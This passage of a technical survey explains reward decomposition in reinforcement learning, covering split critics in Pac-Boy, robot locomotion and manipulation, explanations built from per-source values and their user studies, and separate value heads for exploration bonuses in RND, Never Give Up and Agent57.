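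They tested all three kinds of planning in Pac-Boy, a simplified Pac-Man with up to 75 fruits and two ghosts that move at random. With a discount factor of 0.9, the egocentric agent went to the middle of the maze and stayed there until a ghost came close. At 0.4, it played almost perfectly. The empathic agent played almost perfectly at 0.9, while the agnostic agent rarely ate all the fruit. When they added noise to the rewards, the empathic agent did better than the egocentric one even when its noise had a hundred times the variance, because a low discount factor makes distant fruit hard to detect through noise.

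The empathic update depends on what the whole agent will do next, which in turn depends on all the fruits and ghosts, so an advisor that sees only one fruit has to guess. Giving each head a small problem therefore conflicts with having it describe the agent's actual future. Laroche and colleagues prove that empathic planning reaches the optimal policy if every advisor sees the full state. They have no such guarantee for advisors with a partial view, although empathic planning always converged in their experiments.

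### When the sources use different scales

Adding values also assumes that the rewards are on comparable scales. Simpkins and Isbell (2019), in *Composable Modular Reinforcement Learning*, demonstrated this with a simulated rabbit that has to find food and avoid a wolf. One Sarsa module learned about food and another about the wolf. Multiplying the wolf module's rewards by ten lowered the rabbit's score, which was measured separately from either module's reward.

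This is to be expected, because the multiplication gives the wolf ten times the weight and so changes the task. It is a practical problem for Simpkins and Isbell, who want programmers to be able to combine modules written by different people. Their solution is an arbitrator that learns which module to follow in each state, using a third reward function for the agent as a whole. With the arbitrator, the rabbit's score stayed the same after the rescaling, and the modules could use Q-learning or Sarsa equally well. However, the module values no longer have to sum to the agent's value, so they can't serve as a breakdown of it.

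### Several heads and one actor

HRA and drQ compare every available action, which isn't practical for a robot that can set each motor to any value in a continuous range. Actor-critic methods avoid the comparison by training an actor to propose actions. They also make the same-policy condition easy to meet, since one actor can supply the next action for every head.

MacGlashan and colleagues give a general recipe for splitting the critic in such methods. Give the critic one output per reward source, update each output by the usual rule with its own reward, and add the outputs together (with their weights) before training the actor. They applied it to soft actor-critic, or SAC, a widely used algorithm that rewards the actor for keeping its choices varied. This extra reward is the entropy bonus. The resulting algorithm, SAC-D, repeats these steps:

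1. Draw a past step from memory, consisting of a state s, an action a, the next state s′ and a list of rewards, one per source.
2. Have the current actor propose an action a′ for s′. Every head uses this same action.
3. Add the entropy bonus to the list as another reward, −γβ log π(a′ | s′), where π(a′ | s′) is the probability that the actor gives to a′ and β sets the size of the bonus.
4. Compare two critics. SAC trains a pair and uses the lower estimate, because critics tend to overestimate. SAC-D adds up each critic's weighted components for s′ and a′, and takes all the components from the critic with the lower total.
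5. Compute a target for each head, yᵢ = rᵢ + γQᵢ(s′, a′).
6. Move the heads of both critics towards these targets by reducing the average squared error.
7. Adjust the actor towards actions with a high weighted total, while still rewarding variety.
8. Update the slowly changing copies of the critics that steps 4 and 5 use to compute targets.

In step 4, SAC-D takes every component of a target from the critic with the lower total. Suppose that one critic estimates 4 for food and 10 for gold, and the other estimates 6 and 7. SAC-D uses 6 and 7, because the second critic's total of 13 is lower than the first's 14. Taking the lower number for each source would give 4 and 7, a total of 11, which is lower than either critic's total. MacGlashan and colleagues found that using the critic with the lower total reduced underestimation and improved performance. It also affects the record, because the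 components in any one target come from a single critic's forecast instead of a mixture of two.

Step 2 removes Sarsa's limitation. The action in memory may come from a much older version of the actor, but a′ always comes from the current one, so SAC-D can learn from old experience and still estimate values for the current policy. The entropy head records how much of a state's value comes from the variety of the agent's future choices rather than from the task's rewards. A single-output SAC critic would mix this contribution with the rest of the state's value.

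The components still describe only the policy the agent has learned. At the fork, an agent that goes right has a food component of 0 and a gold component of 10. If the designer triples the weight on food, the same policy is worth 3 × 0 + 10 = 10. But a retrained agent would go left for 3 × 4 = 12, and no one could predict that from the old state values. MacGlashan and colleagues list this among the limitations of their method. SAC-D's benchmark results were close to SAC's only after some changes to how the heads train together.

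### Split critics in robots

Robot rewards often have many terms, such as speed, balance and energy use, so they are well suited to split critics. In an early example, *Reward-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Huang, Wang and colleagues trained a walking robot using a critic with six heads, one each for gait, forward steps, torque, height, orientation and falling. They explicitly rejected HRA's update and used the actor's next action in all six heads.

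The comparison is useful because one version of the robot differed from the baseline only in its critic. With a single head, the total reward began to rise after about 6,000 training episodes, and with six heads after about 4,000. Changing the weights during training to favour the easier terms first reduced this to about 2,000. But on slopes, the single-head and six-head robots did about equally well. The split critic had the higher average score on each of three standard simulated tasks. On Walker2d, however, the averages were 3,162 and 2,399 with standard deviations of over 1,100, so that difference could easily be due to chance.

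The name "Hybrid Reward Architecture" now also covers methods that don't use HRA's original update. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Real-World Online Reinforcement Learning for Robot Manipulation via Centralized Training*, use it for a critic with one head for completing the task and another for grasping. Both heads take the next action from the current actors, so the critic evaluates a single joint policy. Success rates over 20 trials were well above those of HIL-SERL, a strong earlier system:

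| Task | HIL-SERL | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Moving a tennis ball | 60% | 80% |
| Moving a banana | 60% | 90% |
| Returning a pot to its place | 0% | 55% |
| Moving blocks (simulated) | 25% | 95% |

The improvement can't all be attributed to the critic, because Li and colleagues also changed how the gripper learns and let the arm and the gripper share a critic. Grasping a ball is only a means of moving it, but it has its own value in the grasp head because the designers gave grasping a reward.

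*SLAC* (2025) keeps some of HRA's simplification without giving each source its own policy. It has one Q-function per reward term, and each takes as input only the parts of the action that affect its term. For example, a reward for reaching a location depends on how the robot's base moves and hardly at all on its gripper.

Many walking robots learn by PPO, an actor-critic method that trains the actor on advantages. An advantage measures how much better an action turned out than the critic had predicted. *APEX* (2025) uses one critic for moving in the style of an expert and another for the task, so the result depends less on finely tuned reward weights. *GUIDE* (2026) separates rare rewards for the task from frequent ones for progress. *Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution* (2025) gives the critic a head for every reward term and, when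 two terms would push the actor in opposing directions, removes the conflicting part of the less important one.

It is hard to tell how much the split contributes. *Critic Architecture Matters* (2026) compares one critic with two on a humanoid robot that has to walk and reach for things. The robot with two critics completed 65.2 per cent of its reaches, and the one with a single critic 53.8 per cent. But each result comes from a single run, and the runs also differed in the update rule, the training schedule and the reward weights. The paper says the comparison can't separate the critic's effect from that of the update rule.

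PPO also loosens the link between the components and the agent's behaviour. MacGlashan and colleagues point out that methods that train the actor on observed returns depend less directly on the critic's predictions. How the designers combine the advantages also matters. *PUMA* (2026), a system for robot parkour, adds up the weighted advantages for the task, the footholds and smooth movement, then rescales the total, which preserves the proportions between the advantages. *Multi-critic Learning for Whole-body End-effector Twist Tracking* (2025) rescales each critic's advantages before adding them.

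Rescaling the advantages from each reward source before adding them, rather than after, can change whether the actor becomes more or less likely to take an action. Suppose that the gold advantages in a batch of experience have a standard deviation of 10, the food advantages have one of 0.1, and both average zero. An action with a gold advantage of 5 and a food advantage of −0.2 has a total of 4.8, so the actor should become more likely to take it. If we first divide each advantage by its source's standard deviation, the total is 0.5 − 2 = −1.5, and the actor becomes less likely to take it. The sum of the two critics' values would then misrepresent what the actor is learning to pursue, even if both critics predicted the agent's future food and gold exactly.

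## Using the separate values to explain a decision

If an agent picks the action with the highest summed value, its component values can show what it traded off. Juozapaitis and colleagues turn them into an explanation by comparing the chosen action with one the agent rejected. For each source i, their reward difference explanation is

Δᵢ(s, a₁, a₂) = Qᵢ(s, a₁) − Qᵢ(s, a₂)

A positive difference is a reason to choose a₁, and a negative one is a reason to choose a₂. If every weight is 1, the differences add up to the gap between the two total values.

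Suppose an agent chooses between a bridge and a road, and its reward has four sources: gold, food, a penalty for damage, and a reward for each step it survives.

| Source | Bridge | Road | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | 10 | 4 | +6 |
| Food | 9 | 5 | +4 |
| Damage | −8 | −1 | −7 |
| Survival | 40 | 41 | −1 |
| Total | 51 | 49 | +2 |

The agent takes the bridge. The last column explains why, but such a list gets long when a reward has many terms. Juozapaitis and colleagues mention an agent for the video game Dota 2 whose reward had more than ten. They therefore define a minimal sufficient explanation, which keeps only the reasons that settle the choice:

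1. Add up the sizes of the negative differences. Here they come to 7 + 1 = 8.
2. Collect positive differences, largest first, until their sum exceeds that number. Gold's 6 is too small, but gold and food together make 10.
3. Take the smallest reason back out of this set. Without food, 6 remains.
4. Collect negative differences, largest first, until their combined size exceeds what remains. Damage is enough, since 7 is more than 6.

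The explanation is that the agent takes the bridge for the gold and the food, and that it needs both reasons because the damage outweighs the gold alone. Leaving out survival, which isn't needed, shortens an explanation with four sources by only one line. If every reason is needed, the explanation can't be shortened this way.

### Large values that change nothing

A large value matters to a choice only if it differs between the options. Survival has by far the largest value in the table, but the bridge would still win by 11 to 8 without it. Without gold, the road would win by 45 to 41.

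The component with the highest value for the chosen action is not always the one that decided the choice, which is easy to overlook when reading a bar chart. *A Closer Look at Reward Decomposition for High-level Robotic Explanations* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) offers a "shallow" explanation that names the highest-valued component, alongside one based on reward differences. In one of its examples, a robot arm chooses between two places to grasp, both on a blue cube. The chosen place has values of 0.557 for colour and 0.516 for shape, and the rejected one has 0.577 and 0.426. The shallow explanation would name colour, although colour slightly favours the rejected place and the difference in shape decides the choice.

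In *A User Study on Explainable Online Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Systems*, Metzger, Laufer and colleagues (2023) correct for this by subtracting the value of each source's worst action from all of that source's values. The survival values then change from 40 and 41 to 0 and 1, and the gold values become 6 and 0. The gap between the bridge and the road is still 2. They also display the original values because the subtraction can lose information.

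These comparisons need a short list of actions. For continuous actions, such as motor settings, MacGlashan and colleagues measure how far the preferred action moves when one source is left out. They call this the source's influence. In its ideal form it is

Iᵢ*(s) = ‖π*(s) − π*₋ᵢ(s)‖

where π* is the best policy for the full reward, π*₋ᵢ is the best policy without source i, and the bars stand for the distance between the two actions. Computing this exactly would mean training another agent for every source. MacGlashan and colleagues instead keep the current critic and ask how one small step towards a better action would change if the critic's sum left out source i:

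Iᵢ(s) = λ ‖∇ₐQ(s, a) − ∇ₐQ₋ᵢ(s, a)‖

Here λ is the size of the step, ∇ₐ is the slope of the value with respect to the action, and Q₋ᵢ is the weighted sum without source i. The two sums differ only by wᵢQᵢ, so the influence equals λ times the steepness of that term, regardless of the term's value.

For example, suppose that a vehicle chooses a speed a, and that its critic has learned these component values:

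| Source | Value at speed a | Value at speed 3 | Slope at speed 3 | Best speed without this source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress | 20 − (a − 6)² | 11 | 6 | 0 |
| Fuel | −a² | −9 | −6 | 6 |
| Survival | 40 | 40 | 0 | 3 |

The total is highest at speed 3. Leaving out either progress or fuel changes the best speed by 3, while leaving out survival doesn't change it. The slopes show the same pattern, with progress and fuel each having half of the total influence and survival having none.

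The shortcut can miss a penalty's influence because it covers only actions close to the chosen one. For example, a penalty might be flat around speed 3 but rule out a much higher speed that the vehicle would otherwise choose. The penalty's measured influence would be zero, even though removing it would change the decision.

### Faults that the components exposed

In Lunar Lander, Juozapaitis and colleagues expected an agent close to the pad to choose actions mainly to avoid crashing. But when they computed the minimal sufficient explanation for firing the main engine instead of doing nothing, it was based on the terms for speed and distance from the pad. These are shaping rewards, which designers add to guide learning towards the real task. The same pattern held at most other decisions for both the drQ and Sarsa agents, and the rewards for landing and crashing hardly mattered.

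MacGlashan and colleagues found something similar with a different algorithm and the influence metric. Averaged over ten training runs, the shaping terms for position, angle and speed kept a large share of the influence throughout training. They read this as a possible overreliance on shaping. It is not necessarily a fault, since both groups' agents learned to land. Still, the explanation presents the shaping terms as the same kind of reason as the landing bonus, although the designers added them to help the agents land.

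Designers can spot some faults because they know what sign a component should have. A penalty can never have a positive value, yet Juozapaitis and colleagues saw very large positive values in the penalty heads of their HRA agent. They traced these to Adam, the optimizer that adjusted the network's weights. Its adaptive step sizes could push a head slightly above zero early in training, and bootstrapping then fed the error back into the head's own targets, where it could grow. This error would have been hidden in an ordinary critic, because a total that mixes rewards and penalties can correctly have either sign.

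MacGlashan and colleagues saw a milder version in their own agent. After it had learned to land, its crash head's predictions hovered around zero and were sometimes positive. They capped the head's targets at zero and added a training penalty for positive predictions. This kept the values negative and made them easier to read, but the agent landed no better.

They also compared each head's predictions with the rewards that followed. Near the end of an episode, the landing head's prediction stayed flat when it should have risen. The simulator waits many steps after touchdown before giving the landing reward, and the agent's observations don't change during the wait, so the critic's inputs didn't indicate how soon the reward would come. They added an input that counts the steps since the craft stopped moving, and trained new predictors with and without it. Over the last 25 steps of successful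 landings, the typical error fell from 5.61 to 1.05, and the correlation with the true return rose from 0.521 to 0.996.

In the harder version of Bipedal Walker, a two-legged robot has to cross rough ground with obstacles and pits. An untrained robot falls far more often than it walks, so early in training the penalty for falling had more influence than the reward for moving forward. The forward head predicted almost no reward, and the robot learned to stand still. MacGlashan and colleagues started the weight of the falling penalty at 0.01 and raised it to nearly 1 over about a million training steps. With this schedule, the robots made significantly more forward progress during the first 200,000 steps, although the same algorithm eventually learned to walk well without it.

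Influence can also explain single moments. In one run by a trained walker, the forward reward dominated except at two points, where the falling penalty did. At the first, the robot was about to fall into a pit. At the second, it met an obstacle it couldn't pass, and the penalty's influence explains why it stood there instead of toppling over.

### Whether the explanations help people

Experts found all these faults. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* tested people with no AI training. The 124 participants watched an agent make 14 decisions in a simple strategy game, where it chose which of four objects to attack. One group saw only the game. Another also saw reward bars, which showed each action's component values for six reward sources. A third group saw saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the input that most affect the network's output, and a fourth saw both the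 bars and the maps.

Afterwards, the participants described how the agent made its decisions, and the researchers scored their answers. The group that saw both kinds of explanation scored significantly higher than the group that saw neither (p = 0.005). Across all groups, people who saw reward bars scored higher than people who didn't (p = 0.012), but the group that saw only the bars didn't score significantly higher than the group that saw only the game.

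The participants also had to predict each attack before they saw its explanation. No group improved over the 14 decisions. On three of them, the group with both explanations predicted worst and the group with neither predicted best. At another decision, everyone who saw only reward bars was wrong, apparently because the bars didn't show how much the agent's own health mattered. The journal version of the study, *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2020), warns that the combined explanation placed a disproportionate mental load on participants.

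In later studies, people had an easier task, which was to judge which of two rewards an agent gives more weight. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Septon, Huber and colleagues, 2022) tested this with 127 people who judged a simulated driver and 159 who judged Pac-Man agents. Reward bars significantly improved the answers in both. For a driver that earned 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes, people with bars were right 44 or 55 per cent of the time, depending on how the researchers had picked the scenes, compared with 18 and 26 per cent without bars.

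This evidence is weaker than it looks because the bars nearly show the answer. Septon and colleagues suggest that the bars may have suited the task too well. In the Pac-Man study, they also judged each agent's preferences partly from its Q-values, which the bars show.

Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*, used the same driving task and added a video of what would have happened if the agent had taken its second-choice action. The table gives the share of correct answers.

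| What people saw | First study, 115 people | Second study, 49 people |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded scenes only | 31% | not tested |
| Videos of both outcomes | 42% | 40% |
| Reward bars | 45% | 48% |
| Videos and reward bars | 64% | 63% |

In both studies, the combination of bars and videos did significantly better than either alone. In the second study everyone saw the combination last, so practice may have helped, but the same pattern appeared in the first study, where each person saw only one kind of explanation. The bars show the sources of the expected reward and the videos show the events that lead to it, so it makes sense that they complement each other. People didn't notice the benefit. Their confidence was no higher with the combination, and 53 per cent of the second group ranked it last.

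Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, give some idea of how people manage without labelled sources. They trained Ms. Pac-Man agents on four different goals and asked 100 people to identify an agent's goal from an explanation. One explanation listed the reward that the agent expected at each of the next 40 steps, split by time but not by source. People who saw it were right 34.9 per cent of the time, against 25 per cent for guessing. Most of that advantage came from the agent that was trying to lose a life, which people could recognize because it alone expected negative rewards. People who saw a video of the agent in a similar situation were right 53.0 per cent of the time. The study didn't include reward bars, so it can't show how much labels would have helped. As in the driving studies, people's ratings were a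 poor guide, since how well they felt they understood an explanation didn't correlate with their accuracy.

### Whether the explanations are faithful

Septon and colleagues prefer reward bars to saliency maps partly because researchers compute saliency maps after training, while the agent uses its component values to decide. They write that these values "reflect its true decision-making policy". This is right in one sense, since the bars show the component values and the agent takes the action for which their sum is highest. But Septon and colleagues trained the heads with HRA's update, so the bars can include rewards that the agent will never get.

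An explanation can correctly describe how the agent chose an action without predicting what the agent will do. In Cliffworld, the gold bar would help a developer find out why the HRA agent kept walking into a wall, but it would mislead a user who took it as a forecast.

The critic's separate values can explain how the agent chose an action only if the agent used their sum to select it. An agent that compares Q-values meets this condition exactly, and SAC-D meets it approximately. An actor that never uses the critic doesn't meet it.

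Using one policy for every head doesn't guarantee a good forecast either. MacGlashan and colleagues warn that value estimates are the agent's beliefs, "not ground truth". The agent in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* learned by Sarsa, and its reward bars showed heavy future penalties for damaging friendly forts, often when the action being evaluated was an attack on an enemy. The penalties came from random attacks on friends during exploration. Once exploration stopped, the agent appeared never to attack a friend if it had any other option. Only eight of the 124 participants pointed out the exaggerated penalties, and all eight had seen the reward bars.

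Even accurate bars wouldn't show what in the situation produced each value. A low value for damage on the road, for instance, leaves unclear whether the critic is responding to the surface, the weather or the absence of enemies. Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) make this criticism in *Causal State Distillation for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* and train a network to identify the features of the state that matter for each reward source.

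Researchers can check the separate values because the environment provides the reward from each source. After the chosen action, they can let the agent continue and add up the discounted rewards from each source, as MacGlashan and colleagues did for landing. But a reward difference also depends on the value of the rejected action, which normal runs don't test. To test it, researchers have to force that action in a simulator and then let the agent continue with its own policy. Amitai and colleagues made their videos this way, following each alternative for seven steps.

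## Separate values for exploration bonuses and task reward

Food and gold are both task rewards, but many agents also receive a reward that their designers added only to make them explore. Some tasks give reward so rarely that an agent would otherwise have almost nothing to learn from. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the player searches a maze of rooms for keys and treasure. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) reports that an agent acting at random finds the first key only once every few hundred thousand steps.

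The usual remedy is an intrinsic reward, a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states. Researchers call the task's own reward extrinsic, and the agent learns from a mixture of the two:

r = rᴱ + βrᴵ

Here rᴱ is the task reward, rᴵ is the bonus, and the weight β sets how much novelty counts.

### A reward that fades

A simple bonus gives the agent 1/√n on its nth visit to a state. Suppose the corridor agent gets this bonus for entering F, with β equal to 1. The bonus is 1 on the first visit and 0.1 on the hundredth, so it adds 0.9 to the value of K at first and 0.09 by the hundredth visit. K's total value falls from 12.6 to 11.79. A critic with one output would show this drop, but not whether the gold had shrunk or F had become familiar. With two heads, the task value stays at 11.7 and only the bonus value falls.

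Counting visits works only if states repeat, and an Atari screen rarely looks exactly the same twice. Burda and colleagues instead measure novelty with two neural networks, a method called random network distillation (RND). One network has fixed random weights, and the other is trained to predict the first one's output on the screens the agent sees. The prediction error is larger for new screens than for familiar ones, so it can serve as the bonus.

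### When two heads are necessary

The RND agent has one value head for the task reward and one for the exploration bonus, and adds their outputs. They are separate mainly because the two rewards need different treatment at the end of an episode. If the bonus value stopped at "game over", the agent would avoid a risky jump towards an unexplored room, since failing would end its chance of further bonuses. But the agent can still find new rooms in the next game, so Burda and colleagues let the bonus value continue from one game into the next. The task value stops at the end of each game, because otherwise the agent could collect an easy reward near the start, lose on purpose and repeat.

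The heads can also have different discount factors. Burda and colleagues settled on 0.999 for the task and 0.99 for the bonus. A reward 500 steps away keeps about 61 per cent of its size under the higher factor and less than 1 per cent under the lower one.

A single value head predicts only the total return, so it can't bootstrap correctly when task reward and novelty bonuses have different discount factors, or when only the task return stops at the end of a game. Suppose the discount factors are 0.999 for task reward and 0.99 for novelty, and the next state has a total value of 10. The update should carry back 9.99 if all of that value comes from the task, and 9.9 if all of it comes from novelty. If the game has just ended, the correct amounts are 0 and 9.9.

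A second value head is optional when the exploration bonus and task reward share a discount factor and both returns stop at the end of the episode. Burda and colleagues compared one head with two under these conditions on Montezuma's Revenge, using a discount factor of 0.99. They expected two heads to do better, because the critic then learns from each reward separately, but one head did slightly better. Letting the bonus return continue across episodes, which requires two heads, helped the agent find more rooms but left its average score about the same. Separate discount factors made a larger difference. Raising the task reward's factor to 0.999 greatly improved scores, but raising the bonus's factor as well made them worse.

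The table gives the final average scores of the two-head agent with its chosen settings, an agent with no bonus, and a two-head agent whose bonus is its error in predicting the next screen.

| Game | No bonus | RND bonus | Next-screen bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 2,497 | 8,152 | 400 |
| Private Eye | 105 | 8,666 | 33 |
| Venture | 0 | 1,859 | 1,712 |
| Gravitar | 3,426 | 3,906 | 3,371 |
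| Solaris | 3,387 | 3,282 | 3,246 |
| Pitfall! | 0 | −3 | 0 |

These scores are evidence for the RND bonus rather than for the second value head. Both agents with a bonus have two value heads, but the RND agent scored 8,152 on Montezuma's Revenge and the other scored 400. The weaker agent kept moving between two rooms. Because the game sometimes repeated the agent's last action at random, the agent could never predict which room it would be in next, so its bonus never faded.

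Burda and colleagues used the task head to judge when the agent had collected all the task reward it could reliably get. After that point, the agent often began interacting with dangerous objects, for example by jumping back and forth over a moving skull. The researchers suggest that dangerous states are hard to reach and so remain rare in the agent's experience, which would keep the bonus high.

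### Never Give Up and its family of policies

Once a fading bonus is gone, nothing draws the agent back to a familiar state, even if that state leads somewhere new. *Never Give Up* (Puigdomènech Badia, Sprechmann and colleagues, 2020) uses a bonus that doesn't disappear. It measures how different a state is from the others in the same episode, and resets each episode. A multiplier between 1 and 5 increases the bonus for states that are also rare across all of training.

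A permanent exploration bonus would always influence the agent's behaviour, and *Never Give Up* notes that it "cannot be easily turned off" once it is part of the value function. The paper therefore trains 32 policies together, with the weight on the bonus, β, ranging from 0 to 0.3. A single network takes β as an extra input and estimates the total value of the task reward plus β times the bonus. Setting β to 0 selects a policy that pursues only the task.

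This resembles a split by source, but the network never stores the task value and the bonus value separately. Suppose that an agent makes a single choice between exploring and exploiting what it already knows:

| Action | Task value | Bonus value | Total with β = 0.3 | Total with β = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explore | 2 | 5 | 3.5 | 2 |
| Exploit | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

The best achievable total is 3.5 with β at 0.3, and 3 with β at 0. Subtracting these totals and dividing by 0.3 doesn't recover the bonus value, because the totals belong to different policies. The result is about 1.7, but the agent that explores has a bonus value of 5 and the one that exploits has 0.

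### Separate networks in Agent57

Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues (2020), in *Agent57*, kept the family of policies and split each value in two:

Q(s, a, j) = Qᴱ(s, a, j) + βⱼQᴵ(s, a, j)

The number j identifies the policy. Two networks with separate weights estimate Qᴱ and Qᴵ. Both networks update using the action with the highest combined value, so they satisfy the same-policy condition.

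An appendix to the paper proves that, for each policy in the family, the combination converges to the best achievable total. As with drQ, adding the separate updates, here with the bonus weighted by β, gives an ordinary update for the total reward, in this case value iteration, a standard method known to converge.

The argument assumes that updates are exact in every state and that both value functions share one policy and one discount factor. It also treats the bonus as a fixed function of the state and action, although a novelty bonus depends on what the agent has seen before. Never Give Up acknowledges this problem, and its network has a memory and receives the latest bonus as an input, as does Agent57's.

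Agent57 also departs from the proof by compressing the values its networks learn, to roughly √(x + 1) − 1 for a positive value x, because large numbers are hard for a network to learn. A task value of 15 becomes 3, and a bonus value of 3 becomes 1. With β equal to 1, the agent adds these to get 4, which corresponds to an uncompressed value of 24 rather than the correct 18. The appendix includes a version that undoes the compression before adding, but it performed about the same, so the final agent uses the plain sum. The plain sum seems good enough for choosing actions, but the two outputs aren't exact shares of the expected score.

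### What the separation gained

Separate networks helped when exploring and exploiting called for opposite behaviour. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues tested this in an empty 15-by-15 grid room with one coin. Collecting it gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, so an agent maximizing task reward should go straight to the coin, while an agent maximizing novelty should avoid it and visit all the other squares. As they increased the bonus weight, the original Never Give Up network had increasing trouble learning the simple task policy, while the version with separate networks did much better.

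The Atari game Surround has a similar conflict, because scoring a point sends the player back to the start. Never Give Up played it about as badly as a random agent, which scores −10. With separate networks, Never Give Up averaged 9.77, close to the maximum of 10. On ten games chosen for their difficulty, removing the separation from Agent57 lowered its average score by more than 20 per cent, with each game's score capped at human level.

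This is consistent with the RND comparison, where a second head brought no benefit. The RND agent had one policy, whereas Agent57 has to represent 32 policies whose values can be very different. Its designers suggest that a single network struggles with a mixture of rewards that differ in size, frequency and noise, and that separate networks can each adapt to one of them. Agent57 was the first agent to beat the human benchmark on all 57 standard Atari games, but the split was one of several changes. Another was a controller that chooses β and the discount factor for each episode according to recent scores. The controller also operates during evaluation, so Agent57 may play with its bonus switched on. In the game Hero, the controller generally chose a high β throughout training.

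### Switching the bonus off

With separate values, researchers can set β to 0 in a trained agent and see what changes. In the example above, the agent explores when β is 0.3, because exploring has a total value of 3.5 and exploiting has a total value of 3, but it exploits when β is 0. The agent therefore explores because of the bonus, and would do so for any β above 0.2.

The experiment works only if the agent compares these values when it acts. The RND agent doesn't, because it has an actor trained by PPO. During training, Burda and colleagues add the task and bonus advantages and adjust the actor according to the sum. An action with a task advantage of 5 and a bonus advantage of −1 therefore affects the actor in the same way as one with a task advantage of −1 and a bonus advantage of 5. After training, the actor chooses actions without using the critic, so deleting the bonus head doesn't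 change the agent's behavior. A researcher who saw no change might wrongly conclude that the agent had only ever pursued the task, when the actor had also learned to seek novelty.

Even when the agent does act on a head's values, training that head can change the layers it shares with other heads, and ignoring the head at test time doesn't undo the change. In *When Should Agents Explore?*, Pîslar, Szepesvari and colleagues (2021) trained an agent that alternated between acting on a task head and a bonus head, then evaluated it using the task head alone. They also found that agents with a bonus head they never acted on learned differently from agents without one, which they attribute to the head's effect as an extra learning task.

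Another difficulty is that setting β to 0 removes the bonus from the sum but not its influence on the task value, because the task head learned its values under the bonus-seeking policy. Suppose that exploring leads to a room with a task reward of 4, but the bonus-seeking agent misses it half the time because it goes elsewhere for novelty. Ignoring discounting, the task value of exploring is then 2, as in the table. For an agent that pursued only the task, it would be 4, because that agent would always collect the reward. With β set to 0, the original agent still exploits, because it has learned a task value of 2 for exploring and 3 for exploiting.

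If the task head is exact for the bonus-seeking policy, then always taking the action with the highest task value earns at least as much discounted task reward as that policy does, by the policy improvement theorem. A clear drop in task reward after switching to these actions is therefore a sign that the task head's estimates are wrong.

If an agent's score doesn't drop when the bonus is switched off, the bonus may still have been useful, because it may have led the agent to rewards that it now pursues for their own sake. Burda and colleagues trained some agents on Montezuma's Revenge with the bonus alone. In the best setting, four out of five runs still reached a best score of 6,700, because the agent needs keys and doors to get to new rooms. These agents collected keys to find novelty, and the points were a side effect. An agent with a task head could learn from the same experience that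 keys earn points, and would then keep collecting them after the bonus was switched off.

### A comparison of four agents

A better experiment would separate these effects by comparing four agents on the same task:

| Agent | How it gets its task values | What it maximizes at test time |
|---|---|---|
| Bonus on | Learned under the bonus-seeking policy | Task value plus β times bonus value |
| Bonus off | The same values | Task value |
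| Relearned | Learned again, from the same experience, for a policy that pursues only the task | Task value |
| Never had a bonus | Learned in a new training run without the bonus | Task value |

The difference between "bonus on" and "bonus off" measures how much the bonus affects the trained agent's choices. The difference between "bonus off" and "relearned" shows how much the old task values depended on the bonus-seeking policy. The last two agents both pursue only the task, so the difference between them measures what the bonus contributed during training. The relearned agent should use stored experience, since collecting more would give it an advantage. If the design has an actor, the researchers would have to retrain it too.

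A trained Agent57 contains close equivalents of the first three agents. For the most exploratory policy, with β at 0.3, the full value gives "bonus on" and the task network's output gives "bonus off". The task network's output for the task-only policy, with β at 0, is closest to "relearned". The match is imperfect because the exploratory policy has a discount factor of 0.99 and the task-only policy has one of 0.9999.

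### The nearest results

The closest published test covers three of the four agents. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues ran the trained Never Give Up network on 57 Atari games with β at 0 and again at 0.3, and also trained its base agent, R2D2, without any bonus. Setting β to 0 selects values learned for the task-only policy, so it corresponds to "relearned" rather than to "bonus off". These are some of the average scores:

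| Game | Trained without bonus | β = 0 | β = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pitfall! | −5.2 | 7,800 | 1,300 |
| Private Eye | 31,500 | 100,000 | 65,600 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 2,300 | 10,400 | 16,800 |
| Beam Rider | 103,900 | 63,600 | 31,900 |
| Pong | 20.9 | 19.6 | −9.7 |
| Surround | 9.8 | −9.6 | −7.3 |

The average was higher with β at 0 in 45 games, higher with β at 0.3 in 11, and equal in one. So in most games, the exploring policy gave up task reward for novelty. But the agent trained without a bonus beat the β = 0 policy in 37 games, lost in 18, and tied in two. Many of these differences are small, and each average comes from only three training runs.

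In Pitfall! and Private Eye, training with the bonus clearly helped the task-only policy. The benefit must have come through the shared network weights, because by default each policy learned only from episodes played with its own β. Letting the policies share experience slightly lowered the average score on the hard exploration games. But sharing weights hurt performance in games such as Surround, where the later version with separate networks did far better.

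Montezuma's Revenge is unusual because the exploring policy scored higher on the task, although its average is very uncertain, with a reported spread of 6,800 points. Opening a door with a key gives an immediate 300 points and uses up the key. To finish the level, the player has to save two keys for the last two doors, and so pass up easier points. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues explain that the task-only policy would have to connect these early choices to rewards that come much later. The bonus may be making up for a task value that doesn't reflect how useful a state is as a means to later reward, so a drop in score without the bonus doesn't show that exploration is an end in itself for the agent.

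Other researchers have given the agent separate policies as well as separate values. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*, train one policy on the task reward and another on the mixed reward. They require the mixed policy to earn as much task reward as the best task-only policy could:

maximize Jᴱ⁺ᴵ(π) subject to Jᴱ(π) = max Jᴱ

Jᴱ is the expected discounted task reward, and Jᴱ⁺ᴵ also includes the exploration bonus. The best possible Jᴱ is unknown in advance, so the algorithm uses the task-only policy's Jᴱ as a running estimate. If the mixed policy's Jᴱ is below this estimate, the algorithm increases the weight on the task reward, and if it is above, the algorithm reduces the weight.

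In tests on 61 Atari games, an ordinary RND agent had a 0.49 probability of beating an agent trained without a bonus. This shows that a bonus with a fixed weight helps in some games and hurts in others. EIPO had a 0.65 probability of beating the same opponent.

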